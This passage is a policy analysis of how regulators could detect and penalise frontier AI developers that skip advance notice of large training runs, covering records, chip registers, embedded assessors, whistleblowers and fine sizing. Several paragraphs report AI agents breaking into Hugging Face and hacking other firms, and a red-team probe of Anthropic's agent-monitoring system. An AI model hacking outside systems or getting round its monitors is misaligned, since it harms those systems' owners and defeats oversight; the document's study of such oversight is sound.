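| Source of evidence | What it can show before training | What it can show only later |
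|---|---|---|
| Company records | The approved size, budget and dates | The compute used, restarts and late changes |
| Cloud and data-centre records | A booking, its size and who made it | How long the processors worked |
| A chip register | Who has enough processors for a covered run, and where | Whether the processors have moved |
| Power use | That a site has the supply for a large cluster | Roughly when the processors became busy |
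| Assessors inside the company | Plans in documents and meetings | Whether staff did what the notice said |
| Whistleblowers | A plan the company hasn't reported | A hidden run or falsified records |

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a possible international halt to frontier AI research. Many of these checks would also work for a duty to give notice, which is much easier to police than a ban.

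Company records are the best evidence about a run that officials already know of. Scher would have developers keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of computing jobs, and hand over a selection when inspectors ask. Companies would probably accept this more readily than a resident auditor, but the evidence is weaker because the companies write and store the records themselves. A cryptographically signed ledger would help by making later alterations detectable. The law should also require developers to keep the records for as long as the authority can still bring a case.

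California's law on frontier developers similarly combines disclosure with checking. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The state still needs more capacity to assess AI systems. A notice rule would need that capacity too, though comparing a booking with a filing takes less expertise than judging a safety test.

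Cloud companies and data-centre owners have their own copies of contracts and usage records, so a developer that rents processors can't easily misreport its usage without their help. These records are less help with Larkfield, which owns its cluster. Officials could ask its chip supplier and electricity company instead, but neither would know what the processors were for.

A chip register has the same limitation. Larkfield's 50,000 processors would appear on it whether the company was training a model, serving customers or leaving them idle. The register would mainly help officials find missing notices, because it would list the companies that could be carrying out a covered run. Officials could then ask each company for a notice or a signed statement that it had nothing to report.

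Power use can show that a cluster is busy. If each of Larkfield's processors, with its share of cooling and networking, drew 1.4 kilowatts, the site would draw about 70 megawatts. But serving customers also uses power, so for now a power reading can only justify further questions. Scher suggests that software could classify the work from power draw and memory traffic, much as cloud companies already look for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. The software would need access to the chips, and Scher lists checking chip use among the methods that still require substantial research.

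Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training spread over many sites is harder to detect than training in one large data centre. A rule that relied only on satellite images and electricity meters could therefore miss distributed training.

Officials can also use the finished model as evidence, and can investigate if a company releases one far better than its declared training runs would explain. Scher cautions that test scores alone can't prove anything, because nobody can predict capability well enough from compute and data. This check also comes months too late to help anyone prepare, and it doesn't work if the developer never shows the model to an outsider.

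### Assessors inside the company

Outside testers usually access an AI model remotely, shortly before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving independent assessors much the same access as employees, typically in the company's offices. They could use internal systems, read documents, interview staff and attend relevant meetings. The paper compares this with inspections in nuclear power, banking and food production.

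Two trials in 2026 showed that the idea can work on a small scale. In March, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Anthropic's chief executive has since committed his company to a continuing arrangement, and OpenAI's has promised outsiders employee-like access too.

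Neither trial tested whether a company had declared its training runs. Charnock and colleagues focus on the risks of using AI inside the company, and mention compliance with possible future limits on the pace of development only as a later application. Still, an assessor with access to planning documents could notice in May that Larkfield's staff were preparing a larger run than the one in the notice. Few other checks could detect this before training.

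Some safeguards for company secrets would make it harder to find unreported runs. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting assessors' access to what their task requires and physically separating them from unrelated work. This is reasonable for a review of monitoring software, but an assessor who can't see how the company plans its runs can't find one it failed to report. A notice law would have to make reviewing those plans part of the assessor's task.

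The reporting arrangements would need changing too. Under the proposal, assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and serious concerns would go first to a senior employee and then to the board or another oversight body. The government would hear of a concern only if they failed to deal with it. Larkfield's run lasts less than ten weeks, so it could be over before the next quarterly report. An assessor who finds that a company hasn't sent a legally required notice should be free to tell the regulator immediately, regardless of the confidentiality agreement.

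Charnock and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Few organisations are qualified to do this work. If assessments remain voluntary, companies that accept them risk lawsuits and bad publicity, while those that refuse are protected. The proposal also allows contracts that let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. That might persuade a hesitant company to join a trial, but it would defeat the purpose of a compliance check.

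*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows European Commission officials, when they evaluate a general-purpose model, to demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what they looked at. These powers don't help the Commission check a plan, because a planned model can't be evaluated, so it has to request documents instead.

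### Registering plans so that nobody can claim a mistake

Scher's catalogue includes a proposal similar to advance notice, under which organisations and researchers whose legitimate work is close to a banned category would register their research plans with the authorities. The authorities could use software to screen the plans. The main purpose is to stop people from breaking the rules by accident.

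Registration would also leave deliberate offenders with fewer excuses. If the authority approved a banned project, the mistake would be the authority's. But an owner who never registered the project would have bypassed the system, which Scher calls a flagrant violation in itself. Researchers could no longer claim that the boundary was unclear, because they could have found out by registering.

The argument applies well to training runs. A developer near the threshold can easily file a short notice, so officials can reasonably be suspicious if it claims to have misread the rule. But the argument works only if the developer had something definite to register, and a developer can still say it hadn't yet decided to train.

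Scher admits that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict, so officials may struggle to tell from a plan whether a project belongs in a banned category. Existing reviews of clinical trials and experiments on people are also much slower than AI companies would tolerate. A notice based on compute avoids the prediction problem, since officials need only a number and a date, but it covers much less research. Scher cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size, so a legislature couldn't enforce a notice rule that it extended from large training runs to all promising research.

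### People who know about the run

Preparing a large training run takes many people, any of whom may know that the company hasn't filed notice. They can report this before the run begins, which makes them especially valuable for finding missing notices. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to detect secret projects.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026) reports that the EU already has a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report suspected breaches. Such a channel is useful only if employees know about it and trust it. Anyone else can use a separate complaints tool. The article also reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post.

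Paying whistleblowers can also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The same share of a $60 million fine would be $6 million to $18 million, enough to compensate someone for a damaged career. For a $1 million fine it would be $100,000 to $300,000, less than many engineers at a leading laboratory would lose by leaving. A low fine therefore punishes a laboratory less and also makes its employees less likely to report it.

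An insider's report still needs checking, because a junior researcher may have heard about a proposal that managers had already rejected, or may not know that the legal department filed the notice last week. Before accusing anyone, the authority should use the report to decide which records to request.

### What a breach costs

The penalties in the table come from laws and bills with different purposes. Only the EU penalty applies to a duty to notify an authority about an AI model. The others are examples a legislature might copy. The last column assumes a single violation lasting 60 days and, for the EU, a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion.

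| Law or bill | Penalty | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| US merger law | Up to $53,088 a day | Up to $3.2 million |
| California's frontier AI law | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $600 million |
| S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day | At least $60 million |
| FRONTIER Act, most transparency duties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $60 million |

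The merger rate comes from the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, and Rahman gives the limit in California's law.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any promises the provider made under the code of practice. Before imposing a fine, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

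For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the 3 per cent limit would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Lawfare also describes a lower limit of 1 per cent for refusing information or access, but the consolidated text of Article 101 applies the 3 per cent limit to those breaches too. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing an information request. A company that suspects its notice was late therefore risks a fine if it ignores questions about it.

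These powers are still new. In October 2026 the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The investigation concerns incidents, so it may reveal little about how the Commission would treat a missing notice.

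The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938, 2025), which the Republican Josh Hawley introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations join a federal testing programme and supply information on request. They could not release a model unless they complied. The bill covers companies that take steps to start a training run, but doesn't require them to announce one. Its daily fine is unusual because it has a minimum but no stated maximum. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the bill since it went to committee in September 2025.

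The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act gives the $1 million daily limit and says that state attorneys general could enforce it alongside the federal attorney general. The disclosure statement is the closest thing in the bill to an advance notice, but the fine for developing a model without one would be $10,000 a day, or only $600,000 over 60 days.

### When a fine is large enough

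A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

fine × chance of having to pay it > gain from not filing

The chance has to cover the whole process. The authority must detect the run, prove the breach and win any appeal.

Suppose that a law requires 60 days' wait after filing, and that Larkfield skips the notice and begins training 60 days before it lawfully could. The calculation needs several assumptions, none of which comes from data on real breaches:

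- Larkfield's processors are worth $2 an hour each and would otherwise stand idle, so 50,000 of them are worth $2.4 million a day.
- Starting early therefore gains the company $144 million, and it gains nothing else.
- The chance of having to pay is one half.
- The breach counts as one violation and lasts 60 days.

The fine would have to exceed $288 million, or $4.8 million a day. The merger rate would yield $3.2 million, about 1 per cent of that. Even if Larkfield were certain to pay it, the fine would be far smaller than the $144 million advantage. California's limit would deter it even less. The $60 million minimum in the Hawley bill would also be too small, though a court could impose more.

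The EU's limit would be high enough to deter a company with $20 billion in turnover. With a 50 per cent chance of having to pay, a $600 million fine has an expected cost of $300 million, and it would deter the company as long as that chance was above 24 per cent. Turnover-based fines are weakest against a start-up with plenty of investors' money but hardly any revenue, because the limit falls to €15 million, which is far below the gain.

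A drafter could fix this by tying the maximum fine to the value of the processor time a run uses, as export law ties its penalty to the value of the sale. At $2 an hour, Larkfield's run uses about $167 million of processor time. A maximum of twice that amount, $333 million, would be enough to deter the company if its chance of having to pay was above 43 per cent. The law could set the maximum at twice the value of the processor time or a share of turnover, whichever was higher.

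The result depends heavily on the gain. If Larkfield could use its processors for other work during the wait, starting early might be worth only a tenth as much, or $14.4 million. The Hawley minimum would then deter the company at a 24 per cent chance of paying. If an early start let Larkfield release its model before a rival, the gain could be far above $144 million. The length of the breach matters too. If the waiting period can't begin until the company files, as in merger law, the daily fine keeps growing after the first 60 days and, at $1 million a day, would reach $288 million after 288 days.

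A notice-only rule needs much smaller penalties because filing causes no delay. By not filing, the company would gain only some secrecy and freedom from official questions. If that were worth $5 million and the company had a 50% chance of being caught, a fine above $10 million would be enough to deter it. The Hawley minimum would easily do so, but the merger rate and California's limit still would not.

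Nobody knows the true chance of detection, but an authority can learn something about it by comparing the register with separately collected records. Suppose it finds ten covered runs in cloud records collected without looking at the notices, and the register has notices for eight of them. About a fifth of the runs on rented processors may then be missing from the register. This estimate would be uncertain with so few runs and would not cover companies that own their clusters, but it would be better than assuming that everyone files.

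The formula leaves out much that matters to companies. Most want to obey the law, and a leading developer also needs the goodwill of governments, investors and its own staff. But authorities rarely collect the maximum fine. KKR, for example, agreed to pay less than half the maximum for the days it was in violation. The calculation is best used to rule out fines that are plainly too small.

### Stopping the run and holding people responsible

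An order to stop training takes away the advantage itself. On the same assumptions, a 60-day pause would cost Larkfield $144 million in idle processors, which cancels what it gained. But the company would face the pause only if officials caught it. If the chance of being caught were 50%, the pause would have to last more than 120 days to deter a company that faced no other penalty. Once training has finished, an order to stop it is useless, and the authority needs the power to keep the model out of use or off the market until the company has filed and waited.

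The European Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. One example it gives is keeping a model off the market, but it doesn't mention training. In the United States, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials couldn't use one merely because a notice was missing. A notice law should have a separate order for missing notices, lasting only as long as the company needs to file and complete any waiting period.

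The company pays the fines, but a manager decides whether to file. A named officer should therefore sign each notice, as in merger filings. Scher cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts each quarter and sets criminal penalties for false statements. Scher also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions regularly state that no banned research is active or planned. This would be inexpensive, and a dishonest manager would have to deceive or recruit several colleagues, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary.

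Criminal penalties can be powerful. Scher informally estimates that a credible ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate is for a ban on the research itself, so it can't be applied to a filing rule. Prison would be excessive for filing a notice three days late, but is easier to justify for an officer who knowingly signed a false one.

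Honest companies will also make mistakes, and the penalty should give them a reason to report those mistakes. Suppose Larkfield's lawyers discover a week after the deadline that nobody filed. If the fine is $288 million whether or not the company reports the mistake, and it has a 50% chance of being caught if it stays silent, then silence has an expected cost of only $144 million. The fine for companies that promptly correct a missed filing therefore has to be well below $144 million.

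The reduced fine for late filing should be available only to a company that files before officials ask about the run. The company should still have to stop and complete any waiting period, so that it gains nothing by starting early. A company that falsified its records should not qualify.

### A missed date and a hidden intention

If Larkfield's managers approve the run in writing, officials can use the dated approval and the register of notices to prove a missed filing without having to show what anyone was thinking.

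Suppose instead that nobody at the company signed an approval for the training run. The chief scientist wrote in March that the next model would be "our biggest yet", engineers ran trials in April, and the company booked processors in May for unspecified research. Training started on 1 July, and the notice arrived the day before. Officials may be convinced that the company had planned the run since March, but the message could have been a boast, the trials ordinary research, and the processors meant for several smaller models. The authority would have to rule out these explanations and then establish when a vague ambition became a plan. Inspectors could not establish when Iran began planning its plant at Fordow, even with satellite images and leaked designs.

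Intention can matter again when the authority sets the penalty. A company may have intended to train the model without intending to break the law, perhaps because it thought the run would stay below the threshold. The EU's standard is useful here because negligence is enough for a fine. The Commission can point out that a careful company would have estimated the compute and kept track of the deadline, without needing evidence that anyone decided to hide the run.

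A drafter can make hidden plans easier to prove by shifting part of the burden of proof to the developer. The law could presume that a developer had planned a covered run from the day it reserved enough processors for one, unless its records showed another purpose. The company knows why it booked the processors and can easily produce the evidence. A developer that meant to use them to serve customers could show its demand forecasts. One that had kept no records would have to explain why. The presumption should lead only to a civil fine, because a company with poor records may still be telling the truth. To punish an officer for deliberate concealment, the government should have to prove that the officer knew about the run and chose not to report it.
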